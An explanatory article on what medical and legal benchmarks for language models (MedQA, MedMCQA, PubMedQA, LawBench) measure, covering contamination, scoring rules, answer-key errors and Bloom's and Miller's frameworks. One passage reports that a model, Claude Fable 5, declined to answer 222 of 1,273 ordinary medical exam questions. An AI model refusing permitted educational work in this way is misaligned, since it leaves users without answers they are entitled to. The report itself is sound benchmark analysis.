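# Medical and legal benchmarks for language models: what they test and what their scores predict

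## Professional examinations as tests for language models

Researchers compare language models using medical and legal benchmarks, which are collections of professional questions and tasks. Many of the questions come from licensing examinations for doctors and lawyers. Benchmark developers often sort the tasks by the ability each seems to need: recalling a fact or rule, understanding a text, or applying a rule to a particular case.

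Two items (single questions or tasks) from LawBench, a benchmark of Chinese law by Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023), show the contrast. One reads, "What is the content of Article 257 of the Criminal Law?" The model has to recite the article, which punishes violent interference with another person's freedom to marry by detention or up to two years in prison, and by two to seven years if the victim dies. The question contains no hints, so the model must have learned the text of the article or something close to it.

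In the other item, a man named Sun was angry with a fellow villager, Zhang. Sun climbed over the wall into Zhang's courtyard, smashed the television and stereo, burned some clothes, and punched Zhang in the face when Zhang came home. The prompt gives the charge, illegal intrusion into a residence, and the text of the relevant article, which allows criminal detention or up to three years in prison. The model must give the sentence in months, and the reference answer is four.

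The Article 257 item seems clearly to test recall. The Sun item seems to test application, but it may partly test recall too. The article and the facts together allow anything from a short detention to three years, so nobody could derive "four months" from them. The facts do point towards leniency, since Sun paid compensation and Zhang forgave him, but the prompt doesn't include how much courts usually reduce a sentence for that. A model could have learned this from a large number of published judgments.

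### Models, benchmarks and licensing examinations

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers split a very large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have the program estimate, at each point, how probable every possible next token is given the ones before it. Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters, to make this sum small:

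$$-\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual token at position $t$. The sum falls as the model gives higher probability to what people wrote. To answer a question, the trained model produces a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats. Any criminal law it reproduces must come from its parameters, unless the prompt includes the law, as LawBench's prompt does in the Sun case.

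A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Because every model gets the same tasks, their scores can be compared, and developers use them to see where a model lags. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 283 benchmarks and argues that they guide model development as well as measure it.

Good professional questions take a lot of work to write. Experts have to agree on the right answer and invent distractors, wrong options plausible enough to tempt someone who half knows the subject. Examination boards have already done this work, and a computer can mark answers using their answer keys. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, had a further reason to use examinations when they built MedQA from medical board questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Comparable multiple-choice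 sets of the time needed only elementary or middle-school knowledge, so a model that did well on them might be no use for anything harder, whereas board examinations are designed to test whether doctors know their profession.

Examinations also come with a human pass mark. Most people have some idea of what it means to pass the bar, so that result is easier to interpret than a score of 60 percent on a new dataset.

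Examiners set the pass mark for people who have spent years in law school or on hospital wards, and a licence depends on that training too. A pass shows the board that someone with this background also has the required knowledge. Without that background, the same mark supports a much weaker conclusion about a language model, however good the model is. Fei and colleagues raised a related concern, writing that bar examinations are "not always representative of the actual use-cases" for language models and citing earlier work in which ChatGPT passed such examinations but struggled with realistic legal tasks. Newer models have long overtaken the ones in that work, so it is limited evidence about current ones.

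### Prompting, fine-tuning and contamination

A model's benchmark score depends on how the tester prompts it. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only an instruction and the question. In one-shot prompting, the tester adds one solved example before the question, and in few-shot prompting, several. The examples show the model what sort of answer the tester wants but don't change its parameters. They often make little difference or lower the score. On LawBench's multiple-choice knowledge questions, Fei and colleagues recorded 55.2 percent for GPT-4 zero-shot and 54.8 percent one-shot, while Qwen-Chat, a much smaller Chinese model, dropped from 34.0 to 28.6 percent.

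Testers can also have the model write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers have since built this step into newer "reasoning models" by training them on reasoning that models have written (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026, *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy*).

Exam items are hard to sort by ability because answering one item can take several kinds of thinking. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues used a language model to split the written reasoning of seven models into steps and label each step with a type of thinking. On mathematics problems, application accounted for 27 to 44 percent of the steps, depending on the model, and recall for 9 to 28 percent. A typical solution began with recall and understanding, moved on to application and ended with checking. Two human annotators agreed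 closely with the labels on a sample of 1,633 steps. The problems were all mathematical, and the written steps may not match what the model computes internally. Still, the result suggests that "recall" and "application" describe the steps of an answer better than a whole question.

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes the model. After a model's general training, a developer trains it further on a narrower collection of text. One version of LaWGPT, a Chinese legal model, is a general model fine-tuned on 350,000 legal questions and answers. A model that scores higher after fine-tuning may have become better at law, or better at questions that resemble those in the test.

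That leads to contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. The formula above shows why it matters. If an examination question and its answer stand in the training text, training directly rewards the model for predicting that answer after that question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes by which this happens:

- a sweep of the web picks up the benchmark's own files;
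- blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions reproduce the questions;
- collections made for fine-tuning include benchmark-like questions and answers;
- developers add the items on purpose to climb a leaderboard.

Filters that look for identical strings of words miss paraphrases and translations.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts three degrees of overlap as contamination: exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and items drawn from the same source, such as another random portion of the same benchmark. The third criterion is strict enough to cover training on MedQA as its creators intended. Jin and colleagues split MedQA at random and published 80 percent of it for others to train on, so any model trained on that portion would count as contaminated. It is debatable whether such training is cheating or ordinary study, since medical students also work through old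 exam papers.

Contamination can have a large effect on scores. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, cite an experiment in which accuracy fell by up to 13 percent for some model families on a newly written, unpublished counterpart to a well-known set of school mathematics problems. That figure is for arithmetic word problems and does not carry over directly to medicine or law, but licensing questions seem, if anything, more exposed. Jin and colleagues could build MedQA because real and mock examination questions were freely available online, so anyone collecting training text could find them too. A model that has seen a case and its answer can get an application question right by recall alone.

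### Bloom's taxonomy

The labels recall, understanding and application come from education. In 1949 Benjamin Bloom, who helped to run the University of Chicago's examinations, began to gather measurement specialists from across the United States. According to Krathwohl's *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002), Bloom wanted universities to share test questions so that their staff would have less work writing annual examinations. To do this, they needed a common way to describe what a question measured. In 1956 the group published its taxonomy, which had six levels from simple to complex and assumed that a student had to master each level before the next. Krathwohl worked on both this version and the revision published in 2001.

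| 1956 | 2001 | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Remember | Retrieves relevant knowledge from long-term memory |
| Comprehension | Understand | Works out the meaning of a spoken, written or graphic message |
| Application | Apply | Carries out or uses a procedure in a given situation |
| Analysis | Analyze | Breaks material into parts and finds how they relate |
| Evaluation (sixth in 1956) | Evaluate | Judges by criteria and standards |
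| Synthesis (fifth in 1956) | Create | Puts elements together into a new whole |

Besides renaming the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, the revisers separated the kind of thinking from the kind of knowledge, so that one can remember a fact or remember a procedure. They also gave up the strict hierarchy of levels. Explaining something, which the revision puts under Understand, can be harder than carrying out a routine procedure, which comes under the higher level, Apply. Krathwohl maintains that the levels still rise in complexity on average.

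LawBench uses the three lowest levels, which are recall, understanding and application. Reciting Article 257 tests recall, and sentencing Sun tests application. One item that tests understanding describes a quarrel in which a father says his son tricked him into signing over a home, and the son replies that his father signed freely and received the full price. The model must pick the point in dispute from a list, and the correct answer is whether the contract is valid.

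In medicine, a recall question might be "Which of the following symptoms belongs to schizophrenia?", an example from Jin and colleagues. An understanding question might ask the model to turn a patient's own description of a symptom into the standard medical term. One application question in MedQA describes a 27-year-old man with three days of pain on urination, a recent unprotected sexual encounter, white blood cells in the urine and a negative urine culture. The model has to choose the most likely cause, which is *Chlamydia trachomatis*.

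Application means something slightly different in medicine and law. In *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) write deduction as "Rule + Case → Result". For example, if high fever indicates infection and a patient has a fever of 39°C, then the patient is infected. The form is valid, but the rule has exceptions, as most medical rules do (heatstroke also raises the temperature). They class diagnosis as abduction, which means reasoning from observations back to the most plausible explanation. A judge applying a statute reasons largely forwards from rule and facts to a result, whereas a doctor making a diagnosis reasons backwards from the symptoms, and several explanations may fit.

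### Miller's pyramid

The medical educator George Miller proposed a pyramid for assessing clinical skills in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance* (1990) because he was concerned that medical schools tested what students knew and neglected how they would behave with a patient. Its four levels are "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does". *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) lists the usual tests for each level. Written papers and ordinary multiple-choice questions test "knows", while essays, problem-solving exercises and longer multiple-choice questions test "knows how". For "shows how", students examine actors who play patients, and for "does", an assessor watches them in a real clinic.

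Identifying the organism in a urethral infection from a list of the organism's properties is "knows", and working out from the history and laboratory results that the 27-year-old probably has chlamydia is "knows how". The scheme also applies to law. Stating the article on illegal intrusion is "knows", and explaining what it means for Sun is "knows how". Interviewing a mock client would be "shows how", and advising a real one would be "does".

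Sources disagree about which level of competence an examination tests. The ICE Blog's *Education Theory Made Practical*, on medical training, places board examinations at the lowest level, "knows". Jin and colleagues describe the same kind of examination as a test of the ability to apply knowledge, which would put it one level higher. Both can be right, because a single examination may contain both one-line factual questions and long patient cases.

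Peng and colleagues extend Miller's pyramid to language models and assign their highest level, which includes conversations over several turns and writing discharge summaries, to "does", the top of the pyramid. That is too broad a use of the term, which in Miller's scheme refers to what happens in practice. Norcini (2003), in *Work based assessment*, adds that observation has to be routine or covert, since otherwise it becomes another artificial test. A benchmark is a test by construction, so even a very realistic one only reaches "shows how".

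Assessments closer to actual practice aren't necessarily better. Norcini called the idea that assessments of actual practice reflect routine performance much better than test conditions do "sensible but still unproved". Witheridge and colleagues argue that someone who watches a student reach the right diagnosis still can't see whether the reasoning was sound. They cite a study of 65 fourth-year medical students whose scores in staged consultations did not correlate with their diagnostic reasoning. The study was small and took place at one school, but the same problem applies to a model's correct answers.

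Bloom's levels rank kinds of thinking, while Miller's rank how closely a test resembles the job. A very hard case on a written examination can therefore rank high on Bloom's scale but reach only the "knows how" level on Miller's.

### Two kinds of validity

The doubts raised so far concern what testing specialists call construct validity and predictive validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An "application" score has little construct validity if it comes from leaked answers. Predictive validity is the degree to which test scores forecast later performance, for instance whether the models with the highest examination scores also make the fewest mistakes with patients or contracts.

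A test can predict how well a model does the work of a doctor or lawyer without measuring the skills that work needs. If models that recall more facts also tend to be better at everything else, for example, a pure recall test could predict good work. A clean test of application could predict very little if most failures in practice have other causes, such as not asking the client the right question. We therefore need separate evidence on whether the benchmarks can distinguish recall, understanding and application, and on whether their scores predict how well a model does the work.

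## How MedQA turns a licensing examination into a score

In 2020 the best program answered 36.7 percent of MedQA's English questions correctly, and the best models now answer about 95 percent. Knowing where the questions come from and how the answers are scored helps explain what that rise means.

### Where the questions came from

Jin and colleagues collected 12,723 questions in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese and 14,123 in traditional Chinese, for a total of 61,097. They took the traditional Chinese questions from the Taiwanese government's examination website and scraped the English ones from three websites that offer practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). The collection as a whole mixes real and mock questions, so the English score partly, perhaps mostly, measures performance on questions written to imitate the examination.

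The team did little cleaning beyond removing duplicates and shuffling the answer options. Citing fair use, they also deleted one wrong option at random from every English and mainland Chinese question, which left four options each. They randomly set aside 10 percent of each set for development and 10 percent for testing. The English test portion has 1,273 questions, and all English MedQA scores below are based on them.

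The three language sets are quite different tests. In samples of 100 questions from each, 98 of the English questions described a patient and asked for a diagnosis, a treatment or something similar, compared with 25 of the mainland Chinese questions and 31 of the Taiwanese ones. The rest asked for a single fact.

### One question, step by step

One English question describes a 57-year-old man who has had weakness in his right arm and leg for two months and keeps falling. His right forearm has wasted, and the reflexes in that arm are weak. His right leg is stiff, with a positive Babinski sign (the big toe goes up when a doctor strokes the sole). Some relatives have had "musculoskeletal problems". The test-taker must choose which of five options is most likely associated with the cause: two inherited immune markers, a mutation in the gene SOD1, a mutation in the gene SMN1, and a viral infection.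 The answer marked correct is the SOD1 mutation.

A solver could get there like this:

1. Recall that wasting and weak reflexes point to damage in the nerve cells that run from the spinal cord to the muscles, while stiffness and a Babinski sign point to damage in the cells that run from the brain to the spinal cord.
2. Infer from the case that this man has both kinds of damage at once.
3. Recall that amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) causes both, and infer that it fits him better than, say, a stroke, which would not waste his forearm.
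4. Recall that SOD1 mutations cause some inherited cases of ALS.

The question mostly tests recall of medical facts. The reasoning is in sorting the man's findings and seeing what they have in common. A model might skip that step, because texts about ALS mention both the symptoms and SOD1, and the letter it chooses doesn't show whether it reasoned through the findings.

Jin and colleagues print this item with five options. The most tempting wrong answer is probably SMN1, the gene that is defective in spinal muscular atrophy, another disease of the motor nerves. The question gets easier if random deletion removes that option.

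### How an answer becomes a mark

The programs of 2020 always produced an answer, because they gave each option a number and picked the option with the highest one. Today's models write text, and the tester has to find the answer in it. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, found that simple grading programs marked some correct answers wrong because of their format. Small models and medically fine-tuned ones were the worst at following format instructions, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for something short. The *Medmarks* grading program accepts the letter, the exact text of the option, or both, and tries to allow for negation.

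Accuracy is then the share of the $N$ questions on which the model's answer $\hat{a}_i$ matches the key $a_i$:

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

With four options, blind guessing gets 25 percent. Chance-corrected accuracy rescales the score so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect paper gets 1:

$$A_c = \frac{A - 0.25}{1 - 0.25}$$

On this scale the 36.7 percent of 2020 becomes 0.16, and 94.7 percent becomes 0.93.

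A model's MedQA score also depends on how refusals are counted. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined to answer 222 of the 1,273 questions. It scores 79.7 percent if refusals count as errors, the lowest of the four models they tested, and 96.6 percent if refusals are excluded, the highest. The higher score doesn't seem to come from refusing hard questions, since the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong. More than nine in ten refusals were on basic-science questions of the kind in Step 1, the first part of the USMLE. The lower score is more useful for choosing a model for medical students, and the higher one for judging what the model knows.

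### MedMCQA and PubMedQA

MedMCQA comes from the examinations that Indian medical graduates take to win postgraduate places. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) gathered 193,155 four-option questions in 21 subjects. They discarded questions that relied on images or tables, and used a list of keywords, including "India" and "map", to remove others.

Pal and colleagues also split their data more carefully than Jin and colleagues did. Examinations tend to repeat similar questions, so a random split can put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Pal and colleagues used mock tests for training, kept the real examinations for development and testing, and removed from those two sets any question more than 90 percent similar to another. They keep the test answers private and score submissions through a leaderboard, so outside testers often use the development questions, whose answers are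 public.

Pal and colleagues argue that MedMCQA's questions exercise more than ten kinds of reasoning. That seems generous, since the questions average about 13 words, compared with 117 in MedQA's English set, and rarely have room to describe a patient. One example is "Which of the following is a tool used in gene editing?" (CRISPR). *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which tested 14 models in September 2026, describes a typical MedMCQA item as a single fact from one subject. The questions mostly test recall over a very wide area.

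PubMedQA requires much less stored knowledge. The model receives the abstract of a published study and the research question behind it, and answers yes, no or maybe. In Bloom's taxonomy, this task is closest to understanding, but it also takes some judgement about how strongly the findings support a conclusion.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5 percent on MedQA, the lowest of the 14 models, but 77.8 percent on PubMedQA. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a far larger model, scored 94.4 percent on MedQA but only 76.0 percent on PubMedQA. This may be partly because PubMedQA's labels are debatable. One question was whether a count of ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone level do. The labeled answer is "maybe", but all twelve models in the main comparison answered "yes".

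Researchers often report the three benchmarks together as part of MultiMedQA, a suite that also includes consumer health questions that need written answers. Warner and colleagues call the suite mostly saturated and mainly a test of knowledge recall. Whether MedQA's English set mainly tests recall is open to dispute, because it includes long patient cases.

### From 36.7 percent to saturation

The best method on MedQA's English questions in 2020 combined a search engine with a language model. For each answer option, the search engine retrieved relevant passages from 18 medical textbooks, and BioBERT-Large, a model trained on biomedical articles, scored how well the option fitted them. The search engine alone was nearly as accurate, at 36.1 percent.

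The search caused most of the trouble. Two doctors read the top 25 paragraphs it returned for each of 100 English questions and found nothing useful for 68 of the questions. For the mainland Chinese questions, most of which ask for one fact, the figure was 4, and the best method scored 70.1 percent. But the kind of question can't fully explain the difference, because the Taiwanese set also consists mainly of single-fact questions, and the best score on it was 42.0 percent, after machine translation into English.

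| Year of test | System | English MedQA score (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | BioBERT-Large with textbook search | 36.7 | Jin and colleagues |
| 2022 | Codex, five solved examples, step-by-step reasoning | 60.2 | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.1 | Nananukul and Kejriwal |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt, an elaborate prompting method | 90.2 | Saab and colleagues |
| 2024 | Med-Gemini with web search | 91.1 | Saab and colleagues |
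| 2026 | GPT-5 | 96.0 | Okonkwo and colleagues |
| 2026 | Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna (tied) | 94.7 | Nananukul and Kejriwal |

Nananukul and Kejriwal put the human pass mark at 60 percent and expert performance at 87 percent. Jin and colleagues had declined to give a human score, because the best students get nearly full marks and the worst fail.

The rows are not strictly comparable because the testers prompted their models differently. Med-Gemini's setup was also unusual. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned it on MedQA's training questions and let it search the web when its attempts at an answer disagreed. Searching raised its score from 87.2 to 91.1 percent. MedQA's questions came from the public web, so a search could in principle find the question itself.

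At this level the ranking stops meaning much. Nananukul and Kejriwal's top four models scored between 93.95 and 94.66 percent, a gap of nine questions. The 95 percent margin of error on a score is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}$$

which comes to about 1.2 points either way at this accuracy with 1,273 questions. Another set of questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order. All twelve models in the main comparison, including the weakest, answered 668 of the questions correctly, and all twelve missed 12, so more than half the test contributes nothing to the ranking.

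MedQA still separates smaller models well. Those in the same study scored between 67.5 and 94.0 percent, and the mean across the models that Warner and colleagues tested was 78.4 percent. The score could be of some use to a hospital choosing a small model to run on its own computers, but the hospital would also need to know that the same models do far worse when testers remove the answer options.

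MedBullets is a newer set of similar practice cases for the later USMLE steps, posted online since April 2022. Every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on it than on MedQA, which leaves more room to measure improvement. The newer questions may be harder, or MedQA's questions may have appeared more often in the models' training data. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

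### Errors in the answer key

Saab and colleagues had 18 primary care physicians in the United States recheck the whole English test set, with at least three on each question. Each physician first answered without the answer key and noted any missing information, such as a figure that the question mentioned but the dataset lacked. They then saw the key and could change their answer. By unanimous verdict of three-physician panels, 3.8 percent of questions lacked information, 2.9 percent probably had a wrong key and 0.7 percent had more than one good answer.

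These estimates could be off in either direction. The physicians' answers overlapped by about 50 percent on average before they saw the key and about 75 percent afterwards. Some of them had presumably recognised a better answer, but others may have deferred to the key, which would hide errors in it. But they were also generalists answering questions from every specialty in about four minutes each, so they may have rejected some keys that were right.

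*FindTheFlaws* (2025) gives a more alarming figure, but from a much less typical sample of 319 MedQA questions. GPT-4's answer differed from the key on 80 percent of them. On 97 of the questions, neither of two clinicians chose the key's answer. Some of the clinicians had trained under British practice standards, which differ from the American standards the questions use. They also saw GPT-4's answer as they worked, and one of them agreed with it less often after learning that the model did badly on these questions. The 97 questions are therefore candidates for review, and many may have a correct key.

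Nananukul and Kejriwal used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check answer keys in MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MedBullets. It judged the key wrong, ambiguous or no longer the only good answer for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, 60 of the 445 that divided the four leading models, and none of 60 that every model had solved. Removing the 125 doubtful questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 may make some of the same mistakes as the models it checked, since it is also a language model.

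The physicians' figures imply that even a perfect doctor would lose the 2.9 percent of MedQA questions with a wrong key. If the information missing from some questions never mattered, the doctor would score about 97 percent. If it always mattered and the doctor had to guess among four options, the score would be about 94 percent. The best models already score in that range.

Models can beat this ceiling, however, by matching a faulty answer key. When Saab and colleagues removed the questions with missing information or wrong keys, Med-Gemini's score rose only from 91.1 to 91.8 percent, which implies that it had matched the key on roughly four in five of the removed questions. Perhaps the missing figures were unnecessary, or the physicians were wrong about some keys. Med-Gemini may also have learned the question writers' habits from the training questions, which came from the same websites.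 A future score of 99 percent on the uncorrected test would therefore be reason to suspect that the model had learned the key's mistakes as well as medicine.

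## How LawBench sorts legal tasks into memory, understanding and application

MedQA gives a model one score, which doesn't show how much the model relied on recall and how much on reasoning about the patient. Fei and colleagues tried to separate the two in LawBench (2023). They assigned each of 20 tasks in Chinese law to memorisation, understanding or application and averaged the scores at each level. GPT-4, the best of the 51 models they tested, averaged 35.3 on memorisation, 54.4 on understanding and 54.1 on application when the prompt contained no solved example. These averages mix several scoring rules, and the gap between memorisation and application depends heavily on which rules go into each average, so the scores alone don't establish that GPT-4 was much better at applying Chinese law than at remembering it.

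### Twenty tasks on three levels

In the conference version of *LawBench*, Fei, Shen and colleagues (2024) explain that they left out Bloom's three higher levels because the boundaries between them are hard to draw, which makes it difficult to assign a legal task to one level. They acknowledge that some tasks need more than one ability, and they classify each by its main one.

| Level | Tasks | Scoring rules |
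|---|---|---|
| Memorisation (2 tasks) | Reciting an article of law; multiple-choice questions on basic legal knowledge | Text overlap; accuracy |
| Understanding (10 tasks) | Proofreading; finding the point in dispute; classifying marital disputes; sorting clients' questions by topic; reading comprehension; picking out people, places and objects; summarising news; matching opposing arguments; detecting events; finding the words that signal them | F-scores on seven tasks, accuracy on two, text overlap on one |
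| Application (8 tasks) | Naming the article that fits the facts; naming the article that fits a scenario; naming the charge; setting a prison term without the article's text; setting it with the text; multiple-choice case analysis; finding the amount of money in a crime; answering a client's question | F-scores on two tasks, text overlap on two, accuracy on two, distance from the real sentence on two |

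An F-score combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that the model found. It suits tasks where one item can have several correct labels.

LawBench takes most of its material from existing collections. The multiple-choice questions come from JEC-QA, which is drawn from China's national judicial examination, and many other tasks come from a series of competitions called the Challenge of AI in Law (CAIL). The choice of tasks also reflects Chinese judicial practice, in which judges must base their decisions on written statutes, while common-law judges look to earlier cases. Five of the eight application tasks therefore involve finding the right article of law or following a criminal judge's steps from article to charge to sentence.

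Several tasks fit their level poorly. One understanding item asks for a one-sentence summary of a news report about a fire in Shanghai, and the report contains no law. One application item asks for the total value of some stolen chickens, which the document states as 2,094 yuan, so the model only has to find the figure. The scoring makes this easier still by accepting any answer that contains the correct number. In another application item, a company's board appoints one of its directors as manager, and the model must cite the provision that allows this. The model can't work out "Article 114 of the Company Law" from the scenario, so it has to have learned it.

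### Reciting an article

To build the recitation task, students with a legal background helped the team choose 152 sub-laws under five core laws, and the team added recent changes such as constitutional amendments. The prompt names an article and asks for its content, as in the question about Article 257. The answer gets a Rouge-L score, which measures how much of the wording matches. The grading program finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. If that sequence has $L$ words, the model's answer $c$ words and the real article $r$ words, then

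$$P = \frac{L}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{r}, \qquad \text{Rouge-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the article prescribes "imprisonment of no more than two years or detention", which is nine words. One model writes "imprisonment of no more than seven years or detention". Eight of its nine words match in order, so it scores 0.89, although it gets the prison term badly wrong. Another writes "detention or up to two years in prison", which is correct. Only "two years" matches in order, so $L = 2$, $c = 8$ and $r = 9$, and the score is 0.24. LawBench compares Chinese text, but the same thing can happen in Chinese.

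Giving a paraphrase a low score is defensible for recitation, because the task asks for the text of the law. It makes less sense for consultation, where the model answers a question from a member of the public and a good answer could take many forms. GPT-4 scored 19.65 on consultation, and the best model of 2024 scored 24.30. Fei and colleagues concede that Rouge-L does not fully reflect how people would judge an answer. *InternLM-Law* (2025) tests a Chinese legal model on all 20 tasks and then uses human graders to judge its answers to a harder version of the consultation task.

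GPT-4 scored only 15.38 on recitation. This seems to have been a real failure, not just loose wording. When Fei and colleagues read its answers for the 2024 version, they found that it made up the content of articles or treated existing laws as though they did not exist. Wisdom-Interrogatory, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on laws and regulations, scored 43.05.

### Finding the point in dispute

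In the item about the father and son who disagree over the sale of a home, the model has to choose among 16 categories of dispute. The correct one is the contract's validity, but "contract termination" also seems plausible because the father asks the court to cancel the contract. Choosing correctly requires knowing the legal difference between a contract that was never valid and one that comes to an end. The task therefore also requires some memorized legal knowledge, although LawBench classifies it as understanding.

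GPT-4 scored 41.65 here, which is far above chance with 16 categories but would be much less impressive on a four-option question.

### Setting a prison term

One sentencing item describes a local official named Yang who took 191,765 yuan of village money for his eyeglass factory and later returned all of it. Given the facts and the charge, the model must predict the court's sentence in months, which was ten.

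An exact-match score would treat eleven months and ten years as equally wrong, so LawBench measures the distance between the two sentences. The paper describes this score only in words, as a logarithm of the difference between the predicted and actual terms, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One way to write such a score, with $p$ for the predicted term and $a$ for the actual term in months, is

$$s = 1 - \frac{\lvert \ln(p+1) - \ln(a+1) \rvert}{\ln 216}$$

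This is a reconstruction, and the 216 is an assumption that sets how large an error scores zero. It still shows how a logarithmic score behaves. Sun, who broke into Zhang's house, got four months:

- A prediction of six months scores 0.94.
- A prediction of a year scores 0.82.
- A prediction of three years, the legal maximum, scores 0.63.

Predicting a year for a four-month sentence scores 0.82, about the same as GPT-4's average on the whole prison-term task (82.62 out of 100). A model that always answered "12 months" would score about 0.81 on a three-year sentence. A high score on this task therefore doesn't require much legal skill. XVERSE-13B, a Chinese model that hadn't been instruction-tuned, scored 75.68 on prison terms despite getting 0 percent on both sets of examination questions.

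The task also starts late in a case. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Fact Prediction* that studies of judgment prediction rely on facts a judge has already determined, whereas a lawyer preparing for trial has only the evidence. LawBench also supplies the correct charge, so a model can't get the charge wrong and carry the mistake forward. *JurisBench*, a benchmark of civil litigation, links four steps from the cause of action to the final judgment, and leading models did markedly worse when their own errors accumulated from step to step.

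### Why the level averages can't be compared

GPT-4 scored 15.38 on recitation and 55.2 on the knowledge questions, the two memorisation tasks, for an average of 35.3. Its scores on the eight application tasks ranged from 19.65 for consultation to 82.62 for prison terms and averaged 54.1. These averages combine scores on different scales. A Rouge-L score of 50 can mean half the words are right, an accuracy of 50 means half the answers are right, and a prison-term score of 50 is poor.

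The order of the levels changes with the choice of tasks:

| Tasks included | Memorisation | Understanding | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 35.3 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Without article recitation | 55.2 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Without the two prison-term tasks | 35.3 | 54.4 | 44.6 |
| Only the six tasks with right-or-wrong scoring | 55.2 | 49.0 | 63.1 |

The last row uses the six tasks in Stanford AIMS Lab's *LawBench*, a public release of the models' answers that leaves out the 14 tasks with continuous scores. Some of the six are still easier to guess than others, since the examination questions have four options and the client questions have 20 possible topics.

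Across the full benchmark, 43 of the 51 models had their highest average on application, which Bloom's scheme ranks above memorisation and understanding. XVERSE-13B averaged 0.9 on memorisation, 5.5 on understanding and 26.8 on application. Its application average is weak evidence that it can apply laws, since its other scores suggest that it neither knows nor understands them. About two-thirds of its application points come from the two prison-term tasks.

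Scores on a single LawBench task still allow a fair comparison between models, as long as all the models answer in the expected format. The problem arises when scores from one level are compared with scores from another.

### Knowledge and case questions from the same examination

One pair of tasks, the knowledge questions and the case-analysis questions, allows a cleaner comparison across levels because both come from JEC-QA, have four options and one correct answer, and are scored by accuracy.

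In a typical knowledge question, the model must identify which law determines whether a marriage is valid when a Chinese court hears a divorce case with a foreign element. The answer is the law of the place where the couple married. In a case question, two tourists fight over tickets to the Potala Palace in Tibet, and the model must choose the language in which the Lhasa police should question one of them, a Han Chinese man from Guangdong who knows some Tibetan. The correct choice, according to the answer key, is Tibetan.

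| Model | Knowledge questions (%) | Case analysis (%) | Chance-corrected, knowledge | Chance-corrected, cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-72B (2024) | 76.4 | 70.4 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 55.2 | 48.6 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| ChatGPT | 36.0 | 27.4 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| ChatLaw-13B | 28.4 | 28.8 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The three stronger models did worse on cases, by six to nine points. With about 500 questions in each set, the margin of error on each gap is roughly six points, so GPT-4's gap of 6.6 only just exceeds it. Gaps in the same direction for three models are better evidence than a gap for one, but all three answered the same questions, so a few hard cases could have lowered all their scores. ChatLaw-13B, a legal model, scored close to chance on both sets, so its equal scores don't show that it applied the law as well as it remembered it.

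So the case questions were probably somewhat harder. That could be because applying a rule is harder than remembering it, but a model also fails a case question when it has never learned the rule. The Potala Palace question, for example, seems to depend on one rule of procedure, with the details about Guangdong and Fujian added to distract. Case questions are also longer, averaging 212 characters against 145. The comparison removes the difference in scoring but can't distinguish between these explanations.

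Comparing knowledge and case scores also works only for models that reliably choose an option. InternLM2-20B scored 42.0 percent on knowledge and 17.4 percent on cases. The case score is below the 25 percent that guessing would get, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. With one solved example in the prompt, its case score rose to 32.0 percent.

### Sentencing with and without the article

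LawBench includes two sentencing tasks. The first gives the model the facts, the charge and the number of the relevant article, and the second adds the article's text. If a model does badly on the first task because it cannot recall the article, the text should help.

Of the 21 models in the 2024 version, 14 scored lower with the text and seven scored higher. GPT-4 scored 82.62 without the text and 81.91 with it, and ChatGPT fell from 78.75 to 76.84. StableBeluga2, a 70-billion-parameter model, dropped from 76.06 to 65.35. ChatGLM2-6B gained the most, rising from 59.79 to 72.84.

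Fei and colleagues conclude that most models cannot use the article effectively, and that simply retrieving the law and adding it to a prompt may not help much. They may be right, but several other explanations fit the results about as well.

One possible explanation is that the article's text adds little that would change the answer. It gives no new information to a model that can already recall it, and a model that can't must still choose a point in a wide range, as in Sun's case.

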